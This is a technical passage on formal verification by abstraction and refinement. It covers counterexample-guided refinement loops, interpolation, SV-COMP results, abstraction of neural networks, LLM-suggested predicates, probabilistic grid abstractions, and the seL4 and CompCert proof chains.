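| x is even (initial) | x is even |
| x is odd but not 5 | x is odd but not 5; x = 5 |
| x = 5 | x is odd but not 5 |

No run from the initial state reaches the error any more. The second check succeeds, and one round of refinement has proved the program safe.

### When the loop stops

Many other predicates would also have separated 0 from 3. The other states in the group, such as 1, 2 and 4, played no part in the spurious run, so the tool may put them on either side of the split, and its choice determines whether the refinement loop ever ends.

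One natural choice is to step backward from the error. For x to be 5 after a step, it must be 3 before it, so the tool adds the predicate x = 3. A condition found this way is called a *weakest precondition*, and *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems* (2025) uses weakest preconditions as a source of predicates. In this example they work badly. The abstract model can no longer go straight from the start to 5, but it can go to 3 and then to 5, because the initial group still contains 1. The tool adds x = 1, x = −1, x = −3, and so on, which never ends over the integers because each predicate removes one spurious run and leaves another that is one step longer.

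Stepping forward can fail too. Clarke and colleagues' tool separates the states the replay reached from the others in the group, so in this example it would split off 0, then 2, then 4, and never finish.

Clarke and colleagues want the split that adds the fewest abstract states. They proved that finding it is NP-hard, which means no efficient algorithm is known, so their tool uses a fast approximation. But the smallest split is not always the most useful. In the example, "x is even", "x = 3" and "x = 0" each turn two abstract states into three, and only "x is even" leads to a proof.

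If the concrete model has finitely many states, the refinement loop always ends, whichever splits the tool chooses. Each split adds an abstract state, and every abstract state contains at least one concrete state, so there cannot be more splits than concrete states. Clarke and colleagues proved this for properties whose counterexamples are either finite runs or runs that end in a repeating cycle. The second kind covers many liveness properties, and the tool can tell whether such a counterexample is spurious by replaying the cycle a bounded number of times.

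The guarantee can be of little practical use. If x is an 8-bit counter that returns to 0 after 254, stepping backward ends after adding 127 predicates, one for each odd value other than 5. A 32-bit counter would require more than two billion.

No rule for choosing predicates can work for every infinite model, because no program can decide safety for every program. There are only sufficient conditions for success, and *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (Rümmer, 2026) gives two for a related algorithm that searches for invariants. One, bounded reverse depth, requires a number d such that every state that can reach the error can do so within d steps. The example violates this condition because the shortest path from 5 − 2k to the error takes k steps, and k can be arbitrarily large. A proof still exists, and Rümmer notes that the algorithm tends to perform well even on infinite systems,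 which typically violate the conditions.

### Predicate abstraction and interpolation

The example used predicate abstraction, which Susanne Graf and Hassen Saïdi introduced in 1997. With k predicates, each abstract state is a list of k yes-or-no answers, so there are at most 2ᵏ abstract states. A tool finds the steps between them with an automatic solver. Given two lists, the solver determines whether any concrete state that fits the first can step to one that fits the second.

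Because 2ᵏ grows so fast, newer tools seldom build the whole abstract model. In lazy abstraction, they build only the part reachable from the initial states. They also keep a separate set of predicates for each point in the program, since a fact that matters inside one loop is often irrelevant elsewhere.

That leaves the problem of where good predicates come from. A common source is Craig interpolation, named after the logician William Craig. Suppose that two formulas A and B contradict each other. An interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B, and mentions only variables that occur in both. For the spurious run in the example, we can write x₁ for the value at the start and x₂ for the value after one step:

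A: x₁ = 0 and x₂ = x₁ + 2

B: x₂ = 5

Only x₂ occurs in both formulas, so an interpolant is a statement about the state after one step. It is true of every state the program can be in at that point, and it rules out the error. For a longer run, the solver produces one interpolant for each position, and each follows from the previous one and the program's next step. If the tool adds all of them as predicates, the new abstract model has no run of that length from the start to the error.

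The solver extracts interpolants from its proof that the run is impossible. Such a proof tends to use only relevant facts, which makes interpolants better guesses than arbitrary predicates. Rümmer's example is a loop that computes Fibonacci numbers. It keeps two consecutive numbers, a and b, starting from 0 and 1, and at each step replaces (a, b) with (b, a + b). The aim is to prove that a is never negative.

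The statement a ≥ 0 is always true, but it can't be proved one step at a time on its own, because a step from a = 0 and b = −1 leads to a = −1. The loop never reaches that starting state, but a ≥ 0 does not exclude it. Unrolling the loop twice and interpolating gives the missing fact, b ≥ 1. If a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 1 hold before a step, both hold after it.

Interpolation can miss the most general predicate because two contradictory formulas usually have many interpolants. In the first example, "x₂ = 2", "x₂ < 5" and "x₂ is even" are all valid interpolants. A solver limited to equations and inequalities could still complete that proof by showing that x is 0, 2, 4 or at least 6. But if the error were x = 1,000,001, the same approach would need about half a million predicates, while "x is even" would still work.

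Each interpolant can be used to rule out a whole family of runs. Heizmann, Hoenicke and Podelski, in *Refinement of Trace Abstraction* (2009), treat a program as a set of sequences of statements and remove the sequences that cannot be executed. Their example program sets x and y to 0 and then adds 1 to x any number of times. It is an error if either x or y equals −1.

The first spurious run sets both variables, increases x once and ends with y = −1, which is impossible because y was set to 0 and never changed. This holds however many times x is increased, so the tool builds a small automaton that recognises all these runs and discards them together. The second spurious run ends with x = −1. This is impossible because x ≥ 0 holds after the assignment and each increase preserves it, so the tool again discards all such runs. After two rounds, no run that reaches an error remains.

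### Chips and device drivers

Clarke and colleagues tested their loop on a multimedia processor from Fujitsu. The model had about 500 latches, each storing one bit, and about 10,000 lines of code. Two of the best model checkers of the time could not handle it. The new tool abstracted 144 variables, needed three rounds of refinement and found a subtle, previously unknown bug. The gains varied on smaller designs. Checking ten properties of a model of a PCI bus took 546 seconds instead of 2,343, but checking a guidance system took 30 seconds instead of 35.

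The Fujitsu result was not fully automatic, because the company's engineers had first reduced the original design of about 61,500 lines by hand. The loop replays counterexamples on this reduced model, so it could not have revealed a behaviour that the engineers had left out by mistake.

Microsoft's SLAM project applied the method to software. SLAM checked whether Windows device drivers followed the rules for calling the operating system, such as never acquiring a lock they already hold. It used predicate abstraction to translate a driver's C code into a "Boolean program" with the same control flow but only true-or-false variables, one for each predicate. It then searched this program for a violation, replayed any violation on the C code, and added predicates if the violation was spurious.

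This approach suits drivers because whether a driver uses a lock correctly usually depends on a few conditions in the code and hardly at all on the data passing through it. A small set of predicates is therefore often enough. Microsoft turned SLAM into Static Driver Verifier, which it supplies to driver developers. In 2010, SLAM's developers reported that under 4% of the alarms from its second version were false.

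The loop reports only counterexamples that it has replayed successfully, but false alarms remained because the tool analyses a driver together with a simplified model of Windows. If that model makes a call that the real Windows never makes, the tool treats a run containing the call as real.

### Recent competition results

The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) compares automatic verifiers every year. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, describe the latest edition, which had 36,402 tasks for C programs. A tool gets 15 minutes of processor time per task. It earns two points for a correct proof and one for finding a real violation. It loses 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for reporting an incorrect program as correct.

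SV-COMP's *15th Competition on Software Verification* (2026) ranks UAutomizer first overall and CPAchecker second. UAutomizer, from Heizmann's team, uses the method of discarding families of runs. It also won in each of the three previous years, according to the team's own page, Ultimate's *Awards*. CPAchecker offers predicate abstraction with interpolation, among many other techniques.

| Category | Maximum score | UAutomizer | CPAchecker | Winner |
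|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching an error location | 23,331 | 8,243 | 12,866 | CPAchecker |
| Memory safety | 6,529 | 3,957 | 4,646 | Symbiotic (4,738) |
| Concurrent programs | 5,656 | 2,986 | 2,146 | Deagle (4,630) |
| Integer overflow | 13,281 | 10,831 | 8,474 | UParalizer (11,049) |

Refinement loops are competitive, but these scores do not measure CEGAR alone, because most of the leading tools combine several methods. CPAchecker's entry lists more than a dozen. The scores also include penalties, so they are not percentages of tasks solved.

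Code from real systems, including device drivers and command-line utilities, remains hard for every tool. Mopsa won that category with 2,746 points out of 7,140, and CPAchecker came third with 1,496. Mopsa uses abstract interpretation with domains that its developers designed in advance, so it does not need to find a new abstraction for each program. On large programs, such a fast analysis can be more useful than a precise one that runs out of time.

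### Neural networks

A neural network can also be too large to verify directly. In 2020, Yizhak Elboher, Justin Gottschlich and Guy Katz proposed merging neurons to produce a smaller network whose output bounds that of the original, then verifying the smaller network instead.

For example, let the input x lie between 0 and 1, and let two hidden neurons compute max(0, x) and max(0, 2x − 1). The output is their sum, and we want to prove that it never exceeds 3. To merge the neurons safely, we need one neuron whose value is always at least as large as either of theirs. Taking the larger weight and the larger constant gives max(0, 2x). This replaces both neurons in the sum, so the new output is 4x. If 4x never exceeded 3, the original output would not either.

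However, at x = 1 the small network gives 4. A single run of the original network on the same input gives 2, so the counterexample is spurious and the tool splits the merged neuron again. In a larger network it would split only some of the merged neurons. Rounding up is safe only for neurons that raise the output, so the method first sorts neurons by whether they raise or lower it and duplicates those that do both.

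Elboher and colleagues tested counterexample-guided abstraction refinement on networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 hidden neurons, making it far smaller than large language models, which have billions of parameters. Verifying a network that steers a vehicle also requires a model of the vehicle's continuous motion.

Later work merges neurons differently. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes merging neurons whose values have similar bounds, so that the smaller network computes a range that contains the original network's output. The procedure also includes a proof that the smaller network covers the original, so the merging step does not have to be trusted.

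*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses the same kind of abstraction to find input features that are enough to determine a network's classification. It refines an abstract network by merging only some of the neurons that were merged before. The new range of outputs then lies within the old one, so no round loses precision gained in an earlier round.

Another approach keeps every neuron and simplifies what each one computes. A typical neuron outputs max(0, z), whose graph has a bend at z = 0. A verifier can replace the bent line with a straight-edged region that contains it and is much easier to reason about. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats the resulting search as a CEGAR loop. After a spurious counterexample, the method identifies the neurons whose simplification contributed to the false violation.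 It then splits the problem into two cases for such a neuron, z ≥ 0 and z < 0, and the neuron is exactly linear in each.

Unlike the loop in the integer example, these loops must end, because a network has finitely many neurons. In the worst case, the tool ends up verifying the original network after spending extra time on the smaller ones. That last step can still take too long to be practical, because verifying such networks exactly is NP-complete and the number of cases can double with every neuron.

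### Predicates proposed by language models

People often see a useful predicate at once, and language models can now propose predicates too. A wrong proposal does not affect soundness, because the tool uses a predicate only to group states and never assumes that it is true. Suppose a language model suggests "x is divisible by 3" for the program that counts in twos. Since 0 and 3 are both divisible by 3, they stay in the same group, and the spurious run survives. The tool now has a larger abstract model and needs another round, but it has not accepted anything false. The language model therefore does not need to be trusted, though it would if the tool took its suggestions as axioms, as some automatic repairs to Event-B models did.

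Hu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Word-Level Property Directed Reachability with LLM-Driven Semantic Guidance*, tested suggestions from OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, in a hardware verifier. The verifier uses a relative of CEGAR called property directed reachability, which gradually builds an invariant from small facts about which states are unreachable. One of their example circuits has two pairs of 16-bit registers. The second register in each pair counts upward under the same conditions, so the gap between the registers is always the same in both pairs. A designer would notice this quickly, but given an hour, four existing tools failed to prove a property that depends on it.

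The verifier can use a suggestion in three ways, each with its own check:

- **As a predicate.** The suggestion becomes one more building block for the facts that the verifier learns, and each of those facts still needs a proof.
- **As a clause.** The verifier adds the suggestion to its description of the states reachable within one step, but only after proving that it holds for all of them. It extends the clause to later steps only if further checks succeed.
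- **As an assertion.** The verifier tries to prove the property and the suggestion together. If a counterexample violates only the suggestion, the verifier drops the suggestion and starts again.

The standard verifier solved 13 of 33 small arithmetic problems. With o3's suggestions, it solved 23 using predicates, 23 using clauses and 28 using assertions. Results on twelve larger designs were more mixed. The table gives times in seconds for four of them, all with the same underlying engine.

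| Design | No suggestions | Predicates | Assertions | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-processing kernel | 614 | 3 | 30 | 3,445 |
| Flash memory controller | 300 | 77 | 101 | 54 |
| Processor cache | 1,510 | 360 | 19 | 2,404 |
| Processor bus delay | 1,279 | 1,244 | 2,807 | over an hour |

On the signal-processing kernel, predicates made the proof 200 times faster, while clauses made it more than five times slower. Even a true clause can slow the proof, because the solver must consider it in every later query. Hu and colleagues found no way of using suggestions that was best in every case, so a practical tool might run several in parallel and stop when one succeeds.

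Language models can also propose larger pieces of a proof. *ConVer* (2026) uses them to write a contract for each function in a C program, stating what the function requires and guarantees. A verifier checks the contracts, and a CEGAR loop repairs those that fail. With three different language models, the tool verified between 82% and 96% of 45 benchmark programs. More than 93% of the successful cases took a single iteration, so the first contracts for these programs usually needed little or no repair. On eleven programs with more difficult loops and recursion, the success rate was between 55% and 64%. All three language models were relatively small or cheap, and stronger ones would probably do better.

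## Abstraction with error bounds and probabilities

The state of a physical system consists of real numbers, such as temperatures and speeds, which a simpler model will rarely reproduce exactly. Requiring exact simulation therefore rules out many useful simplifications. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, relaxed the definition so that the two models only have to stay close.

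### Approximate simulation

Suppose we can measure the distance between any two observations. A forward simulation from a concrete model C to an abstract model A is an approximate simulation with precision ε if the observations of any two states it pairs are at most ε apart. Setting ε = 0 gives exact simulation. In an approximate bisimulation, C must also be able to match A's steps.

By induction, every run of C has a run of A that stays within ε of it at every step. C is therefore safe if A avoids the unsafe set enlarged by ε. If a tank overflows at 100 litres and ε is 2 litres, it is enough to prove that the level in A always stays below 98 litres. If C has to reach some region, we prove that A always reaches that region shrunk by ε.

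Errors add up along a chain of models. Girard and Pappas prove that if B approximates C with precision ε₁ and A approximates B with precision ε₂, then A approximates C with precision ε₁ + ε₂. Ten refinements with an error of 0.1 each can give a total error of 1.

One way to find a suitable ε is to find a function V of the two states that is never smaller than the observed distance, where A can always match a step of C without increasing V. If V starts at or below ε, A can keep the observed distance within ε at every step. Girard and Pappas compare these functions to Lyapunov functions, the energy-like quantities that engineers use to prove that a system settles down. They also give a procedure that computes the best possible ε, but it may never finish for infinite systems.

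### Halving and doubling

Suppose that a real number x halves at each step. The abstract model does the same but rounds each result to the nearest multiple of 0.1. If the error is e before a step, halving reduces it to 0.5e and rounding adds at most 0.05, so the new error satisfies

e′ ≤ 0.5e + 0.05

If e is at most 0.1, then e′ is at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. The initial rounding error is at most 0.05, so the error never exceeds 0.1, however long the system runs.

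No smaller bound would work. Starting from 0.8, the real state goes through 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on towards 0. If the model rounds halves up, it matches the real state down to 0.1 and then stays there, because 0.05 rounds up to 0.1. The error therefore gets arbitrarily close to 0.1. We also can't use this model to prove that the real state ever falls below 0.05, even though it does.

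Now let the state double at each step. The bound becomes

e′ ≤ 2e + 0.05

Starting from 0.05, the error bound grows to 0.15, 0.35, 0.75 and so on, reaching 102.35 after ten steps. This bound is somewhat larger than necessary, because doubling a multiple of 0.1 gives another multiple of 0.1 and needs no rounding. But the initial error alone can still grow to 51.2.

A finer grid helps little, because each extra step of useful prediction requires a grid twice as fine, and ten extra steps require one about a thousand times finer. A finer grid also helps little in chaotic systems, such as the weather, where small differences grow exponentially although the state stays within a bounded region. The error bound soon becomes as wide as that region, and the model then no longer narrows down where the state is.

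We may still be able to prove that such a system is safe. Suppose that a controller can add −1, 0 or 1 after each doubling, and that x must stay between −1 and 1. We divide this range into 20 cells of width 0.1. The controller adds −1 if x is at least 0.5, adds 1 if x is below −0.5, and otherwise adds nothing. If x is between 0.9 and 1.0, the next state lies between 0.8 and 1.0, which covers two cells. Checking all 20 cells in this way shows that each leads to two cells inside the range, which proves that x never leaves it. The controlled system still doubles small differences, so the model can't be used to predict x ten steps ahead. The proof works because the controller measures x again at every step, so the model only has to predict one step.

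### Running the controller on the real system

In ordinary refinement, the concrete model may drop any behaviour that the abstract model allows. This rule fails when a controller designed on the abstract model has to run on the real system, because the controller chooses the inputs while the environment chooses among the possible outcomes. The abstract model must include only inputs that the real system can carry out, and every outcome that can happen.

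An alternating simulation is a relation between real and abstract states. If it pairs a real state x with an abstract state s, then for every abstract input at s there must be a real input at x such that each real state the real input could lead to is paired with an abstract state the abstract input could lead to.

Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, found two practical problems with alternating simulation. First, the right real input may depend on the exact state. Suppose a robot is slightly to the left or right of a doorway, and the abstract model puts both positions in one cell with an input "go through". The robot must steer right if it is on the left, and left if it is on the right. An alternating simulation permits this, but a controller can't determine which way to steer if its sensor reports only the cell.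 Second, the finished controller may have to contain the whole abstract model and track its state, and such models can have millions of states and billions of transitions.

Their alternative, the feedback refinement relation, has two stricter conditions whenever it pairs x with s:

1. Every input available at s is also available at x, as the same input.
2. If the real system can go from x to x′ under that input, then every abstract state paired with x′ is a possible successor of s.

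The controller for the real system is the abstract controller plus a device that reports the current cell. For the controlled doubling system, it is a table with 20 entries. The word "every" in the second condition also covers measurement error. If a sensor might report either of two neighbouring cells for a state near their boundary, the relation pairs the state with both, and the abstract model has to allow for both. Reissig and colleagues proved that a feedback refinement relation is necessary as well as sufficient for connecting controllers this way. Some earlier methods worked only for certain systems, such as those in which any two runs with the same inputs converge. Reissig and colleagues' method has no such restriction, and they used it to plan a vehicle's path and land a simulated aircraft.

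Building a grid by hand leaves plenty of room for mistakes. Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, list four that inexperienced modellers often make:

- The cells do not cover every state that the system can reach.
- The model omits a transition, for instance because the modeller tested only a few points in a cell.
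- The modeller deletes an inconvenient behaviour without proving that it is spurious. A coarse model of a car often allows the car to stay in one cell for ever, which makes it impossible to prove that the car arrives. Deleting that loop is sound only if the real car must leave the cell.
- The modeller translates the requirement wrongly, for instance by counting a cell as part of the goal when only half of it is.

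Each of them can make a proof about the abstract model worthless for the real system.

### Systems with random disturbances

A worst-case model is often useless for a system with random disturbances, such as gusts of wind, because a strong enough gust could always cause a crash. The aim instead is to bound the probability of a crash. The usual abstract model is a Markov decision process, a state machine in which a controller chooses an action and the next state is random, with known probabilities.

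Suppose that x halves at each step and then receives a random push, equally likely to be anything between −0.1 and 0.1. From the cell between 0.2 and 0.3, the chance of landing in each cell depends on where exactly x is:

| Next cell | From x = 0.2 | From x just below 0.3 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 50% | 25% | 25% to 50% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0% | 25% | 0% to 25% |

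No single set of probabilities is right for the whole cell. An interval Markov decision process (interval MDP) therefore stores the range in the last column. Some proposals for guaranteeing the safety of AI systems also rely on models of this kind. Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2024), in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, give the general form. If T(t | x, a) is the probability of landing in cell t from state x under action a, the range for cells s and t is

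min T(t | x, a) ≤ p ≤ max T(t | x, a), over all x in s

To compute a guarantee, the tool uses the worst probabilities within the ranges at every step. The real probabilities always lie within those ranges, so the real system does at least as well as the computed bound. The bound may be too pessimistic, because the worst case can combine probabilities that no real state would produce together. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) reduces this pessimism by adding constraints on clusters of cells.

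The relation behind this argument is a probabilistic simulation, which matches whole distributions instead of single steps. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) requires that, whenever a real state x is paired with an abstract state s, each abstract action has a real input and a choice of probabilities within the ranges that together meet one condition. It must be possible to draw the next real state and the next abstract state jointly so that each has its correct distribution and the two are paired with probability one. For a grid, this means that the true probability of landing in each cell lies within that cell's range.

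One can also allow the pairing to fail occasionally. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that when a system is random, its closeness to its abstraction can be guaranteed only with some probability. In *Correct-by-Design Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-agent Systems*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a relation with two error terms. Paired states differ by at most ε in what an observer sees, and the pairing holds at each step with probability at least 1 − δ. In one of their tests, two agents each have ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.002. The δ terms accumulate when agents work together, so twenty agents with δ = 0.002 each would have a combined δ of 0.039 per step.

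### Small risks over many steps

Suppose we use an abstract model to prove that the probability of failure is at most 0.003 per step, from every safe state and whatever has happened before. The probability of completing 100 steps without failure is at least 0.997¹⁰⁰, or 74%, so the probability of failure is at most 26%. If the true rate is 0.002 per step, the probability of failure within 100 steps is 18%.

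The bound is correct, but it could still lead us to reject a good design. If the requirement is a failure probability of at most 20%, the real system meets it, but we can't prove that from the abstract model. This is the probabilistic version of a false alarm, and a finer grid may remove it. Long runs also require a very low proved rate, such as about 0.0001 per step to guarantee a failure probability of at most 1% over 100 steps.

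The phrase "whatever has happened before" matters because a gust of wind often lasts for several steps, while most methods assume that the disturbances at different steps are independent. A drone that the wind has just pushed off course is more likely than usual to be pushed again, so multiplying the average rates gives a wrong answer. The modeller can fix this by making the wind part of the state, but that adds a dimension to the grid.

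### The cost of each dimension

Each dimension multiplies the number of cells. With ten cells per dimension, a system with three dimensions has 1,000 cells and one with six has a million. The size of an interval MDP grows even faster, since it stores two numbers for each action and each pair of cells. With k cells per dimension, n dimensions and m actions, it stores 2mk²ⁿ numbers.

Mathiesen and colleagues avoid much of this storage by assuming that the noise is independent across dimensions. The probability of landing in a cell is then a product of one probability per dimension, so they only need to store bounds on the factors, which takes 2mnkⁿ⁺¹ numbers. Nazeri and colleagues use the same idea for models learned from data.

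| System | Cells | Memory with independent noise | Memory for an ordinary interval MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 6 dimensions (Mathiesen and colleagues) | 262,144 | 237 MB | about 1.1 TB |
| Linear, 7 dimensions (Mathiesen and colleagues) | 2,097,152 | 2.3 GB | about 70 TB |
| Robot in a plane, 4 dimensions (Nazeri and colleagues) | 810,000 | 3.4 GB | 80 GB |

The two linear systems are easier than their dimensions suggest, because they have no control inputs and their grids have only eight cells per dimension. Their average guaranteed probability of staying safe was still above 95%. For a four-dimensional model of a pole balancing on a cart, in which a neural network describes the motion, the average was 0.4%, a sound guarantee but too low to be useful in practice.

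Wang and colleagues handle 20 agents with 100 cells each, which gives 10⁴⁰ joint states. A plain table of values would take 2.4 × 10⁴¹ bytes, but their method needs less than 8 MB because it stores values for each agent separately and combines them. This works because the agents do not affect one another's motion, their noise is independent, and each agent bases its actions on its own state and the team's progress with the task. The problem is therefore closer to 20 small systems with a common goal than to one 20-dimensional system.

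The number of dimensions alone is therefore a poor measure of progress. *IMPaCT* (2024) presents a tool for building interval MDPs in parallel and includes a case study with 14 dimensions. A grid for that case would have 16,384 cells with two cells per dimension, and 100 trillion with ten. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compares tools for random systems, and half of its twelve established benchmarks have only one or two continuous variables. Engineers can sometimes reduce the dimension before building a grid. For robot arms with many joints, *CSymPlan* (2026) plans in a smaller space that describes the arm's task instead of the positions of all its joints.

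### Bounds learned from data

If nobody has equations for the system, one can estimate the ranges from recorded transitions. Nazeri and colleagues assume that they know a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the next state can change when the current state or the input changes a little. Their method builds the ranges in four steps:

1. Collect the recorded transitions that start in a given cell under a given action.
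2. Around each recorded outcome, draw a box large enough to contain the outcome from every other state in the cell under the same disturbance. The Lipschitz bound determines its size.
3. In each dimension, count how many boxes lie entirely within a target interval and how many at least touch it. The first count gives a lower estimate of the probability and the second an upper one.
4. Widen both estimates to allow for chance in the sample.

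In the experiments, the widths were chosen so that all the ranges are correct at once with at least 95% confidence. For the robot in a plane, the guaranteed probability of reaching the goal was 50% with 1,000 samples per cell and action, 79% with 5,000 and 87% with 25,000. These probabilities account for the disturbances that the robot will meet. The 95% confidence is about the data, so in up to one in 20 datasets some range may be wrong and the guarantee may be false.

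Earlier data-driven abstractions could not handle a robot with a four-dimensional state. Abstracting one took about 182 billion sampled transitions, 25,000 for each combination of 810,000 cells and nine actions. A simulator can supply that many, but a real robot taking one step per second would need almost 5,800 years.

Raising the confidence level takes much less additional data than narrowing the statistical margin. Under Nazeri and colleagues' sample-size formula, reducing the chance of a wrong range from 5% to 0.5% would take only about a tenth more data in this case, while halving the width of the margin would take four times as much.

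Rare failures are particularly hard to exclude. If a transition never comes close to occurring in 25,000 samples, the upper bound on its probability is still about 0.1%, and a risk of 0.1% per step could add up to more than 9% over 100 steps. Since the upper bound is never zero, a model learned this way can't guarantee that a system with random disturbances will stay safe forever.

The stated confidence also depends on assumptions that the samples do not test. Nazeri and colleagues assume independent noise in each dimension as well as the Lipschitz bound, and *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) assumes a known Lipschitz bound for its nonlinear systems. When the dynamics are unknown, that bound has to come from engineering knowledge because there are no known equations from which to calculate it. If the bound is too low, the boxes are too small, and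 the ranges can exclude the true probabilities however much data one collects.

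## Chains of refinement from specification to machine code

Approximate models can lose precision at every link of a chain. Programs and digital circuits have discrete states, so people can prove exact refinements between their models, and a chain of exact refinements loses no precision, however long it is. If machine code refines a C program and the C program refines a specification, then the machine code refines the specification. The C program does not appear in this conclusion, so a mistake in the formal description of C can't make the conclusion false as long as both proofs use the same description, though it may make one of the proofs impossible.

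### The layers of seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, so it provides only basic services, such as threads, memory protection and message passing, and leaves most device drivers to ordinary programs. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) used the proof assistant Isabelle to link three layers with two refinement proofs. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein) later extended the chain to the machine code.

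| Layer | Size | Proof that it refines the layer above |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | – |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines of Isabelle, generated from 5,700 lines of Haskell | 110,000 lines, 8 person-years |
| C program | 8,700 lines | 55,000 lines, under 3 person-years |
| Machine code | 11,736 instructions, from a newer version with 9,500 lines of C | almost fully automatic |

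The scheduler, which decides which thread runs next, shows how the layers differ. In the abstract specification, it may pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread. In the executable specification, it searches a set of queues from the highest priority to the lowest and lets threads of equal priority take turns. The C program implements those queues with pointers and arrays. The abstract specification allows every choice made in the lower layers, so refinement holds. But nobody can use the abstract specification to prove that higher-priority threads run first, because it contains no such rule.

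Both proofs use forward simulation. The models also include the programs running on the kernel, which may change any memory they can access in any way. The result therefore covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones.

Matching the steps of the two specifications took only about 20% of the effort in the first proof. The other 80% went into invariants, and the project needed more than 150 of them. Many justify shortcuts in the code. For example, the kernel must not reuse a block of memory while anything still refers to the objects there. The kernel keeps a tree that records which access rights derive from which, and it only checks whether the right to the block has any children. Two invariants make this quick check sufficient. Any object that refers to others has an access right somewhere in the system, and any right to an object inside the block descends from the right to the block. So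 if the block's right has no children, the block contains no objects that refer to others.

The second proof needed no invariants about the C code, because the executable specification already contained most of the difficult detail. The proofs took about 20 person-years in total, including nine for tools and libraries, while designing and writing the kernel took 2.2. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for another kernel would take six person-years.

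Changes can take a lot of work because every invariant has to hold throughout the kernel. A new system call that combined several existing ones took less than a person-week to verify. A new kind of single-use access right changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware were correct. The seL4 Foundation's current list includes some less obvious assumptions, one of which concerns virtual memory, the hardware's translation of the addresses that programs use. The kernel proof assumes that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs. The team proved conditions that should ensure this, but people chose those conditions, and Isabelle can't check that none is missing. Another assumption is that devices able to write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel. Some processors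 have a unit that restricts such devices, but according to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, no verified version of the kernel takes it into account.

The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defects in the verified code since 2009, though it has found small defects in the unproved parts.

### CompCert's theorem

The 2009 proof stopped at C, so a compiler bug could still have made the running kernel violate its specification. One remedy is to prove the compiler correct. *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (Leroy, 2009) did this for CompCert, which translates a large subset of C into assembly code for PowerPC processors. Leroy wrote most of the compiler, and its proof, in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq.

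Write S ⇓ B if program S can run with behaviour B. A behaviour records the program's input and output, and whether it stops, runs for ever or "goes wrong" through undefined behaviour. For a source program S and its compiled version T, the aim is

if S cannot go wrong, then for every B, T ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B

This is ordinary refinement with an exception for undefined behaviour. The theorem that Leroy proved has the implication the other way round:

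if Comp(S) = OK(T), S ⇓ B and B does not go wrong, then T ⇓ B

Here Comp(S) = OK(T) means that the compiler accepted S and produced T. This direction is easier to prove because the proof can follow the source program step by step. It is sufficient because both languages are deterministic. T has only one behaviour for given inputs, so if S's behaviour B is also a behaviour of T, it is the only one. If the target language were nondeterministic, T might do B on some runs and something forbidden on others.

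The verified part of CompCert consists of 14 passes through eight intermediate languages. For instance, an early pass replaces C's various loops with one simple kind, and a later one assigns variables to the processor's registers. Each pass has its own theorem of the same form. If S has a behaviour B that does not go wrong, the first pass produces a program that also has B. Since B does not go wrong, the second pass's theorem applies to that program, and so on down to the assembly code. If any pass fails, the compiler reports an error and produces no code. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, so people have to test whether CompCert accepts the programs they need.

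The final theorem does not refer to the definitions of the eight intermediate languages, so of the language definitions, only those of C and the assembly language must be trusted. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) identifies software that must also be trusted, including Coq's proof checker, the tool that translates the Coq program into the programming language OCaml, and OCaml itself.

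### When two proofs do not meet

seL4 has a proof from its specification down to C, and CompCert has one from C down to assembly. Joining them looks easy, and the seL4 team did compile the kernel with CompCert. But Sewell and colleagues found the result unsatisfactory because the two proofs might not mean the same thing by "C".

The C standard leaves many points open, and each project settled them differently. Some of these differences are harmless. The seL4 proof treats overflow in signed arithmetic as an error and shows that it never happens, while CompCert gives overflow a definite result. A program that never overflows behaves the same under both definitions.

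Memory is a bigger problem because the two proofs model it differently. In the seL4 proof, memory is a single function from addresses to bytes, while in CompCert it is a collection of separate blocks, and a pointer consists of a block and a position within it. An operating-system kernel allocates raw memory and then uses it for different kinds of object, which the C standard does not really provide for. If CompCert's definition of C counts one of these operations as going wrong, CompCert's theorem guarantees nothing about the compiled kernel, even if the seL4 proof shows that the operation is safe under its own definition of C.

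To close the gap, someone would have to prove that the kernel under CompCert's definition of C refines the kernel under seL4's. Even stating this is difficult because the two proof assistants use different logics. Sewell and colleagues also point out that the way Isabelle represents the kernel's C code would require a separate equivalence proof for each program. They decided they might as well compare the C program directly with the machine code.

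### Checking each compilation

This alternative is translation validation. The compiler can be an ordinary one with no proof, and after each compilation a tool tries to prove that the output refines the source. For seL4 it works in three stages:

1. Convert the C program, exactly as the kernel proof defines it, into a graph of simple operations on memory and machine words.
2. Convert the machine code into the same kind of graph, using a formal model of ARM instructions that researchers have tested against real chips.
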